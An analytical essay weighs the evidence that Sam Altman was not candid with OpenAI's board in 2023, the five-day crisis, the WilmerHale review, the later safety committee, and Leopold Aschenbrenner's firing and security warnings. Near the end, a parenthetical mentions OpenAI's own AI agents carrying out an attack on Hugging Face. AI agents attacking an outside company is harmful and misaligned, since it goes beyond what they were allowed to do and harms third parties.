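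These quoted denials are general and contain no alternative version of the conversation, so they are hard to compare with McCauley's account of the three variants.

The four witnesses also provide weaker evidence than it first appears. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's material, and Sutskever's concerns helped prompt the directors to act, so on some points all four may be repeating what Murati saw or heard. The best-supported allegations rest on firsthand accounts. McCauley heard Altman's assurance about the safety reviews, Murati heard his claim about the lawyers, and Sutskever received his conflicting messages about how the company would be run.

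All four have an interest in how people remember these events. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and have a decision to defend. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. But Sutskever also has a lot to lose by damaging OpenAI's chief executive. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

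Eddy's questions at the deposition pointed to another possible motive, loyalty to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Possible loyalty to Anthropic is a fair reason to read Toner's account with some care, but it does not explain Sutskever's, since he was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger and had wanted Altman gone long before it.

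### What The New Yorker added

In April 2026, a month before most of this testimony, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. They had spoken to Altman many times and to more than 100 people with close connections to him. They also published material from the memos that circulated inside OpenAI.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, not Sutskever, had compiled some of those documents. This may be the investigation's most useful contribution to the dispute over candor. Amodei is hardly neutral, since he now runs Anthropic, but he is a separate source. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, almost three years before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots, so his complaints from his time there can't have depended on them.

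Farrow and Marantz found no single damning act. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the article, Marantz described small episodes that together convinced people like Sutskever that they could not trust Altman with such a powerful technology. Some were trivial, such as colleagues' recollection that Altman had apparently claimed to have been a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

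People also told the reporters that Altman had concealed some of his financial interests and had deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. These claims overlap with the allegations about the Startup Fund and the deployment safety board.

The reporters also said that OpenAI's leaders had considered a plan to offer advanced AI to competing governments, including those of China and Russia. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that the plan was one of many ideas and never went ahead. The episode may reflect on the leaders' judgment, but it is not evidence that Altman misled his directors.

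The interviews are not all independent evidence, either, because someone who has already heard that Altman lies will probably notice his next inconsistency and forget the promises he keeps. Farrow said that a majority of their sources felt they couldn't rely on any baseline of truth from Altman. That is striking, but it is better evidence of his reputation than of what he told the board on a particular day.

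Farrow thinks Altman tends to tell different groups what each wants to hear, a less dramatic explanation than Altman's harshest critics give. He said Altman had acknowledged some problems of this kind, described himself as a people pleaser and talked about having changed. This is probably the most sympathetic account that still fits the testimony, but it wouldn't clear Altman of the board's charge. Directors can't do their job if they hear only what will please them, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

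### OpenAI's own review

Long before any of this became public, OpenAI had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on March 8, 2024, and announced that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company. It never released a full report.

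According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- the firing resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman
- the cause was not a worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners
- the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal
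- the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond

OpenAI has cited this review in response to Toner, but the published findings do not settle whether Altman misled the board. The directors' "loss of trust" could have arisen because he repeatedly misled them or because they wrongly believed he had. OpenAI did not state in the summary whether WilmerHale thought he had given the board false information about a safety review, or whether he had told the directors about the Startup Fund.

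The finding about product safety is also compatible with McCauley's testimony. She complained that Altman had told the directors something untrue about the two unreviewed variants, not necessarily that the variants were dangerous.

The summary does weaken the former directors' case on procedure. They had said their decision followed a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale concluded that they had acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever, who voted with them, agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He also said that WilmerHale had interviewed him. He knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he was too far removed to judge the integrity of the investigation.

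WilmerHale's conclusions deserve some weight because the firm saw far more evidence than any reporter or juror. But OpenAI was the firm's client and published the conclusions itself, and without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers rejected the specific allegations, confirmed them or decided they didn't need to rule on them.

### Why the verdict did not settle it

The trial ended on May 18, 2026, with a verdict for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had sued after the legal deadline. The verdict was not a finding on whether Altman had been candid with his board.

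Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have had to decide directly whether Altman had been candid with the board. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the testimony about 2023 was meant to help jurors decide whom to believe. A successful appeal could revive his claims, but Altman's candor with the board would still be a side issue.

### Which allegations hold up?

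| Allegation | Best evidence | Answer from Altman or OpenAI | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media | Toner, under oath | It was a research project built on an existing model | Rests mainly on Toner; explained rather than denied |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the Startup Fund | Public record of his ownership; Toner's word that the board did not know | The arrangement was temporary and he had no financial interest | Ownership documented; the concealment rests mainly on Toner |
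| He told directors that three variants had passed a safety review when only one had | McCauley, under oath; Hagey's similar account | He disagreed in general terms with the witnesses | Specific first-hand testimony; disputed |
| He told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety review | Murati, under oath; screenshots in Sutskever's memo | He disagreed in general terms with the witnesses | First-hand testimony with some documents; concerns an executive, not the board |
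| He tried to remove Toner after her paper | Sutskever, under oath; Altman's side | He handled it clumsily | Not seriously disputed |
| He lied to other directors in order to remove her | Toner; Hagey's account | He did not try to manipulate the board | Disputed |

No public document proves that Altman knowingly lied to the board. The strongest evidence for the board's claim about his candor is his assurance about the safety reviews. It was a specific statement to the directors about something they were responsible for, and a former director has described it under oath. The omissions about ChatGPT and the fund also fit the complaint, but each has a plausible innocent explanation.

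The evidence makes it more likely than not that Altman was "not consistently candid" with his directors, in the ordinary sense of those words. That conclusion is easier to defend now than in November 2023, when the public had only the board's word for it. The case that he is a habitual liar is weaker, since it relies on second-hand stories, Murati's selection of screenshots and the impressions of people who had fallen out with him. The directors' claim that they decided after a deliberative review also looks wrong, based on evidence from one of the four directors who made the decision.

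## What did the board's decision, and its silence about the reasons, change?

On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Altman and told almost nobody why, though they could have explained their decision. The staff who forced his return complained about both the dismissal and the lack of explanation.

### Five days in November

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around noon that Friday, minutes before it took effect. Murati, the interim chief executive, had known since the night before, according to Brockman. After Altman had been told, Sutskever called Brockman, who was losing the chairmanship but was supposed to keep his job and report to the new chief executive. The directors said in their announcement that they anticipated a "seamless transition". Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

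Staff heard little more than the public did about the reasons for the board's decision. Sutskever defended the decision at a company meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Axios obtained an internal memo telling employees that the reason was not "malfeasance". Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati two days later, said it was not a specific disagreement about safety either, and by Monday staff still had no explanation.

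Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back and reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday he and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted to rehire them both. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that jurors in Musk's lawsuit were later shown texts between her and Altman from this period. He asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The directors appointed Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, instead of Altman.

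Sutskever said in his deposition that, at one meeting during these days, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her view of a charity's duties is defensible, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, not to keep a business alive no matter what, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people who were about to lose their company. The staff quoted her reply in their letter to the board, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced.

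Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and the signers of the letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. A threat to resign together is usually weak because each person worries that the others will stay, but that worry mattered much less with a job waiting at Microsoft.

The OpenAI employees who signed the letter said they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI board member, as the new directors. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations.

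Early reports put the number of signatures at more than 500. By Tuesday, at least 725 of roughly 770 employees (94%) had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). A later count was 745, or 97%.

The signatures show overwhelming support for Altman's return, but they are poor evidence that he had been candid with the board. Most signers had not seen the board's evidence, which was one of their complaints. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, refusing must have felt conspicuous.

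### Why Sutskever changed sides

The Guardian reported that Murati and Sutskever had both signed, and their signatures mattered more than the rest. By signing, Sutskever was demanding his own removal from the board. According to DailyAI, he posted that day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and said he would do everything he could to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he was threatening to quit.

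Sutskever later testified that he signed to save the company, which suggests that the post was not a retraction of the charge against Altman, though readers could easily take it as one. He said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He also said he had not been worried about losing his equity. He had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, so he learned how damaging it could be only after he had voted.

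Sutskever's reversal did not force the others to give in, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors and nobody at OpenAI could outvote them. On Tuesday the board was still "prepared to test employees' willingness to quit", according to a source in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors were meanwhile exploring legal action. The directors agreed to a deal that night.

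### What the directors got in return

Altman returned as chief executive and Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became chairman, Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board and promised an independent review of what had happened.

The outgoing directors' defeat was partial. One of the four who dismissed Altman kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that all of them go. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and a law firm would examine the events. In a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced, Nadella welcomed the changes to the board as a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

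Altman was off the board for about fifteen weeks. On March 8, 2024, after the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced that he would return to it and that three new directors would join: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

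The new board was formally more independent than the old one. Altman was the only OpenAI executive among its seven members, while three of the six members before his dismissal had been executives. But the new directors owed their seats to a settlement that put Altman back in charge, and they had just seen directors lose their seats after trying to remove him. Taylor (2023) wrote in November that he intended to step away once the transition was finished, but he was still chairman the following September.

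### Why did they say so little?

The directors' explanations have come out in pieces over several years.

One explanation for the silence is that the directors feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them. That was why Sutskever kept his memo from the full board. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board. This was a decent reason for secrecy until noon on Friday, when Altman found out. After that, silence mostly helped him, because he was running a campaign and the board wasn't. Farrow and Marantz reported that he gathered advisers at his home, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky.

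Protecting sources is a better reason for the silence, because it still applied after Friday. Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal Murati's role in Sutskever's memo. Toner has also said that employees feared retaliation. But protecting sources doesn't explain why the directors withheld their own experiences. They could have described the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund and the safety reviews, as McCauley and Toner later did, without exposing Murati.

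Legal caution is also understandable, because a board that publicly accuses a named executive of dishonesty may have to defend every detail in court, so lawyers tend to recommend a short statement. In testimony at the 2026 trial, the directors were accused of following bad legal advice. The experts in Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. They are probably right, because a lawyer can estimate the risk of a lawsuit, but it was the directors' job to weigh it against the risk of losing the company. The directors had also already taken some legal risk by accusing Altman of a lack of candor, without getting the benefit of an explanation.

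The board's caution in public did not prevent it from briefing a few executives in private. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board had chosen her to run the company, and if she didn't think it had made its case, the other executives were unlikely to be satisfied.

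A simpler explanation is that the directors had no plan for explaining the dismissal because they didn't expect to have to persuade anyone, and they were improvising by the time the staff revolted. WilmerHale found that the directors thought the dismissal would ease internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilize OpenAI. That fits Sutskever's surprise at the staff's reaction and his view that the board was inexperienced.

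The old board members' continued silence over the following months is easier to defend, because WilmerHale was interviewing witnesses. Toner described her May 2024 podcast appearance as her first long interview since the investigation closed (Hetzner reproduced her post). Still, for half a year the public had a one-sentence accusation from the old board, followed by a summary from the new one.

### Would publishing the evidence have changed the outcome?

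The case that an explanation would have changed the outcome starts with the employees' letter. Its signers asked for evidence, and some would presumably not have signed if they had received any. The obvious thing to publish was the false assurance about safety reviews, because staff who worked on those reviews could have checked it. If even a third of the employees had refused to sign, the executives' claim that the company would vanish without Altman would have been less convincing. An explanation on Friday evening would also have reached employees before Microsoft offered them jobs.

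Sutskever and Murati already knew most of the evidence that Altman had been dishonest, yet both signed the letter calling for his return. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". They could want him back without believing he was honest, and colleagues with less evidence and the same fear could have reasoned the same way.

Publishing the whole memo might even have backfired. Altman's supporters could have rebutted its weakest second-hand claims within a day, and people would then have doubted the stronger ones too.

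Later events don't show whether the board could have kept Altman out by explaining its reasons when it fired him. He kept his job after Toner and McCauley made their allegations public in May 2024, and after several witnesses repeated them under oath in 2026. But by then a new board supported him, and most of the staff had already taken his side.

I doubt that publishing the reasons would have kept Altman out. The directors' best chance would have been to write a short list of things they had witnessed themselves, and give it to the executives before the announcement and to the staff soon after. Even if that had failed, it might have won the directors better terms, such as a promise to publish the review in full. The new board would also have found it harder to describe the affair as a loss of trust without saying who had misled whom.

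### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was the main new oversight body created in the following year. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 after disbanding the Superalignment team, as Quartz noted, so the departures that month are a more direct cause than the events of November 2023. Altman was initially a member. The committee was first asked to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security processes and make recommendations to the board.

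In September 2024 Altman left the committee, along with Taylor and several of the company's technical and policy experts, according to Time. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee's powers would grow at the same time. The new chairman was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board in August. The other members were Seligman, retired general Paul Nakasone and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman.

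The committee's most important power is to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a launch that the rest of the board wanted. Five months later, OpenAI (2025) described this power as the committee's own.

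The power to delay a single release is an improvement on paper. The old board could dismiss the chief executive, but that was far too drastic a response to a premature product launch. A power to delay is much easier to use, and using it need not lead to anyone losing a job.

The committee's weak point is its source of information. OpenAI said that "company leadership" would brief it on safety evaluations, but the old board had complained that it could not rely on what the company's leader told it. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, which should help if those teams feel free to contradict their bosses.

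### Did the attempt weaken oversight or start a record?

The pessimistic reading is that the board's attempt to dismiss Altman removed the directors most willing to act and made oversight look foolish. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him lost their seats within a week. Any director who considers doing the same will remember that the board had clear legal authority and held out for only five days. Toner and McCauley themselves wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

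On a more hopeful reading, the dismissal led people to put on record things that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. Toner later testified before a Senate subcommittee as a former director who could describe how oversight had worked in practice. In Musk's lawsuit, a magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant, so lawyers could question Sutskever about his memo line by line. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that much of the trial centred on the episode, which OpenAI insiders call "the Blip".

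Some of that testimony was new. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, said its members "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. This supports Toner's account, but Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly impartial. Altman also had to face the directors' accusations in public, though he often replied by asking for the specific testimony, as Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

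Musk would probably have sued over the nonprofit mission anyway. The jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The record is useful to outsiders trying to judge OpenAI's leaders, but it took more than two years to assemble and the directors did not plan it, whereas OpenAI lost willing overseers immediately. The pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth about control over OpenAI.

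### Was the board justified?

The five questions give different answers for the dismissal and for the statement.

| Question | The dismissal | The public statement |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the matter? | Very; directors cannot oversee a chief executive whose word they doubt | Very; the public had good reason to ask why he was leaving |
| How good was the evidence? | Good on a few things the directors had witnessed, poor on much of the memo | The same, but the directors showed none of it |
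| Did they try inside channels? | Not enough; they held no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond | No; they could have briefed executives and Microsoft first |
| Did they reveal more than necessary? | Does not apply, since a vote discloses nothing | They said enough to damage Altman but too little for anyone to check |
| Could they expect it to help? | Only if staff and investors accepted it, which the directors seem to have assumed | Hardly; it gave nobody a reason to support them |

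The directors had good reason to act against Altman, but dismissing him that Friday was premature. Sutskever said he had been considering it for at least a year, so taking a few more weeks to question McGrew, Kwon and others would not have been a long delay. There was a real risk that Altman would find out and push Toner off the board first, but an outside lawyer could have conducted a handful of discreet interviews, and the directors would have had a case they could defend when they dismissed him.

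The statement is harder to excuse, even though later evidence has largely confirmed its central charge. WilmerHale concluded that it accurately described the board's decision and reasons, and according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said the review also found that the board had acted in good faith. But an accurate accusation can still be unfair if its target can't tell what he is accused of doing. The directors could have spared Altman's reputation by saying only that they had lost confidence in him, or they could have given two or three examples so that he could reply and everyone else could judge.

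## Why was Leopold Aschenbrenner fired, and were his security warnings right?

Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few OpenAI employees who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Five months later, in April 2024, OpenAI fired him and told staff that he had leaked information. He says he had only shared a harmless draft for feedback. He also says he would have kept his job if he had not told board members in 2023 that OpenAI was an easy target for spies.

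Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI has published the memo he sent the directors, the draft, or the formal warning he says he received, so the explanation of his firing depends largely on his own account. His warning about security is easier to judge because much has since become public about how OpenAI guarded its technology.

### The memo

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19 and joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team in 2023. He gave his account of his firing in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on June 4, 2024. Patel introduced him as a friend.

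Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or "key algorithmic secrets". Someone who steals only the algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods behind a model, still has to train a model but can skip much of the expensive trial and error.

The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a Reuters report that NDTV republished in November 2026. Aschenbrenner showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, and he says most of them found it helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of directors.

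He says he learned within days that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had "hassled" them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted to Patel he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic.

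### Which incident?

It is unclear what the security incident was. The only break-in from 2023 with a detailed public account is one The New York Times revealed in July 2024. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the Times article. Executives told the staff and the board about it that April.

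The Times treated this as the breach Aschenbrenner had alluded to on the podcast, but the dates don't fit his story well. OpenAI says it dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined, and his own account supports that timing. He told Patel he was fired just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee's first equity vests, usually a year after joining. If so, he started around April 2023 at the earliest. Staff already knew about the break-in by then, so he could hardly have written a memo several weeks before it happened.

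Either a second incident, which nobody has described in public, prompted Aschenbrenner to write to the directors, or he misremembered the order of events. Patel added a footnote to the transcript saying that an item he had previously linked was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but he did not identify the right one. If there was a second incident, OpenAI had more security trouble in 2023 than outsiders know about. If there wasn't, the directors already knew about the break-in when Aschenbrenner wrote to them, and he added an argument about how serious it was.

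### The draft and the firing

The alleged leak concerned a different document. About two months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He shared the draft with three outside researchers for feedback, using his work account. He says he first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The draft still contained a link to internal slides, but the outsiders couldn't open it.

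By his account, nothing came of this for more than six months. In spring 2024, a lawyer took him aside for a chat that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI and government involvement in it, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he did during the board crisis. OpenAI went through his files, found that he had shared the draft, and fired him.

The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, broke the news that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Izmailov was a researcher who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what either man was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his version, but no comparable account of Izmailov's case has appeared, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated Izmailov fairly or whether the two cases were connected.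 The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and noted that Altman had regained his board seat the month before. Two dismissals are weak evidence of a purge, though the timing looks suspicious.

Aschenbrenner says that when he pressed OpenAI on what in the draft was confidential, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years, which also ended in 2027. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also noted that the timeline was already public.

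This answer is good but incomplete, because a research team's deadline for solving a problem is different from a company's internal view of when AGI might arrive. The part about not setting timelines for preparedness may also have been news to outsiders, depending on how he worded it. Still, if that line was the most sensitive thing in the draft, the leak was very minor.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also gave other reasons for firing him. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he did not at first remember whom he had sent the draft to. It also objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

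### Did the memo cost him his job?

Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him "because of the security memo". When Patel asked about this, Aschenbrenner said he meant the warning he had already received over the memo.

Transformer's headline that Aschenbrenner was fired for raising security concerns goes further than his own claim. He describes something like the ordinary disciplinary rule that a second offence gets a harsher penalty than the first. OpenAI could sincerely have believed it was firing him for the leak, even if it would not have done so without the memo.

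OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including how he described its security. Her denial contradicts the idea that OpenAI fired him for speaking up. It is less clear whether it contradicts the narrower claim that an earlier warning was the deciding factor, because her published reply did not mention a warning.

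| Claim | Aschenbrenner's account | OpenAI's public answer | Support from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sent directors a memo about security | Yes, after an incident in 2023 | It appreciated his concerns | The Times and Reuters both report it |
| He got a formal warning for doing so | Yes, from human resources | None | None |
| The "leak" was a draft he sent to three researchers | Yes, with sensitive details removed | It told staff he had leaked, without giving the public details | None |
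| Staff often shared such drafts | It "happened all the time" | None | None, though he says dozens of former colleagues found the firing "insane" |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty and the board crisis | Yes, shortly before the firing | None | None |
| The memo turned a warning into a firing | OpenAI told him so | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" | None |

There are decent reasons to believe him. His story is specific, he volunteers unflattering details, and OpenAI holds the documents that could disprove it. But employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, so the company's silence on most points means little. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, was sympathetic but noted that readers had heard only one side and could not know what it left out.

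At least one of his recollections was imprecise. He told Patel that the November 2023 staff letter did not call for an independent board, but its signers had asked for two new lead independent directors.

Another story, if true, would undermine Aschenbrenner's picture of himself as careful with secrets. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that two people said they heard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny this through representatives, and Goldman reports that the alleged disclosure had nothing to do with the firing.

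The most likely explanation is that OpenAI regarded the draft as a breach and punished it more harshly because he already had a warning on his record. This would fit what he remembers and, read generously, what the company said. But he is the only public source for the remark linking the warning to his firing.

### Was he right to tell the directors?

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he was right to send the memo to the board. The directors could hardly make sure that AGI benefited everyone if another country could copy OpenAI's technology. He had already raised the matter with colleagues and leaders, and he revealed nothing outside the company.

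The best defence of OpenAI is that it objected to how Aschenbrenner raised his concerns. He had been at the company for less than a year, and an executive might reasonably want to hear about a problem before the directors ask about it. The memo's wording could matter too. As the Times pointed out, federal and California law forbids OpenAI to bar people from working there because of their nationality. If he had cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues in general, human resources had good reason to step in. But he says the memo was about weak defences against foreign governments, and nobody can settle the point without the text.

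The memo may have been poorly worded, but Aschenbrenner says he was warned for sharing it with the board. A warning for that discourages employees from taking bad news to the only people with authority over the chief executive. That same year, the directors were concluding that they could not rely on what Altman told them, so they needed more memos from junior staff, including tactless ones.

### Was he right to share the draft?

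Sharing the draft has to be defended on different grounds from whistleblowing, because Aschenbrenner wanted comments on his ideas and was not trying to expose anything. It therefore doesn't matter whether internal channels had failed.

Aschenbrenner defends sharing the document by saying that staff regularly sent safety ideas to outside researchers. He does not claim that anyone gave him permission. If he is right about the practice, OpenAI punished him for something it tolerated in others. Otherwise, he leaked the document, though only to three people he had chosen.

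Sending the document outside the company was also a little careless. Aschenbrenner had just told OpenAI that its secrets were poorly protected, so he might have asked a manager before sharing a document about its plans, and he should have noticed the link to the slides. A reprimand would have been fair, but firing him for the draft alone seems harsh, and by his account OpenAI thought so too.

Aschenbrenner did not dispute OpenAI's right to fire him. He told Patel it would have been reasonable for the company to say that it disagreed with him and no longer trusted him to follow its position. He complained that it had called him a leaker instead.

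### How good was OpenAI's security?

In the memo, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI was badly protected and that foreign governments, China above all, could take advantage. The evidence that OpenAI was badly protected is now fairly strong, but the evidence that foreign governments could take advantage is much weaker.

The 2023 forum break-in supports the first claim. An outsider reached employees' technical discussions, though not the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, but Reuters reports that the hacker came away with details about GPT-4. This suggests that OpenAI was discussing valuable information in channels that all staff could read. If OpenAI's dates are right, Aschenbrenner already knew about the break-in when he wrote the memo, so it helps show that he was reasonable at the time but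 can't count as later confirmation.

The break-in does not show that a foreign government was involved. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no such ties. But they did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so law enforcement never investigated whether they were right.

There is some evidence of interest from China. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had disclosed an attack by SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based there. The group posed as a ChatGPT user asking for customer support and sent employees emails with malicious attachments. Opening an attachment would have let the attackers take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts. If OpenAI's account is accurate, somebody in China was probably trying to break into its systems, and its defences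 worked against at least one fairly simple attack.

The best evidence that Aschenbrenner was right about OpenAI's security weaknesses came in the Reuters report of November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had complained about security to top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If the five are right, others had raised the problem before Aschenbrenner arrived.

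The sources described specific security weaknesses. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

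OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. OpenAI said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor all of its code. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, which is consistent with the sources being right about the past.

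Outsiders have since shown that some of the weaknesses were real. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. Hacktron benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

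Other independent researchers found bugs that let them read employees' internal communications, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article from September 2026. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported, but that it needed to move faster. (The attack that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out on the company Hugging Face that summer was a different kind of failure, since nobody was stealing from OpenAI.)

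The Hacktron break-in comes close to a direct test of what Aschenbrenner said about algorithmic secrets. If three people at a small firm could reach OpenAI's code, an intelligence agency presumably could too. But the three had help from a 2026 AI model. Reuters' sources thought the monorepo's size and complexity might have deterred some attackers in the past, whereas AI agents can now sift through it. So the break-in does not prove that the same attack would have worked in 2023.

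None of this shows that OpenAI was worse than its competitors. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China. That theft is much closer to what Aschenbrenner feared than anything known to have happened at OpenAI. In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and got into Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

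### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, or trying to. He has pleaded not guilty.

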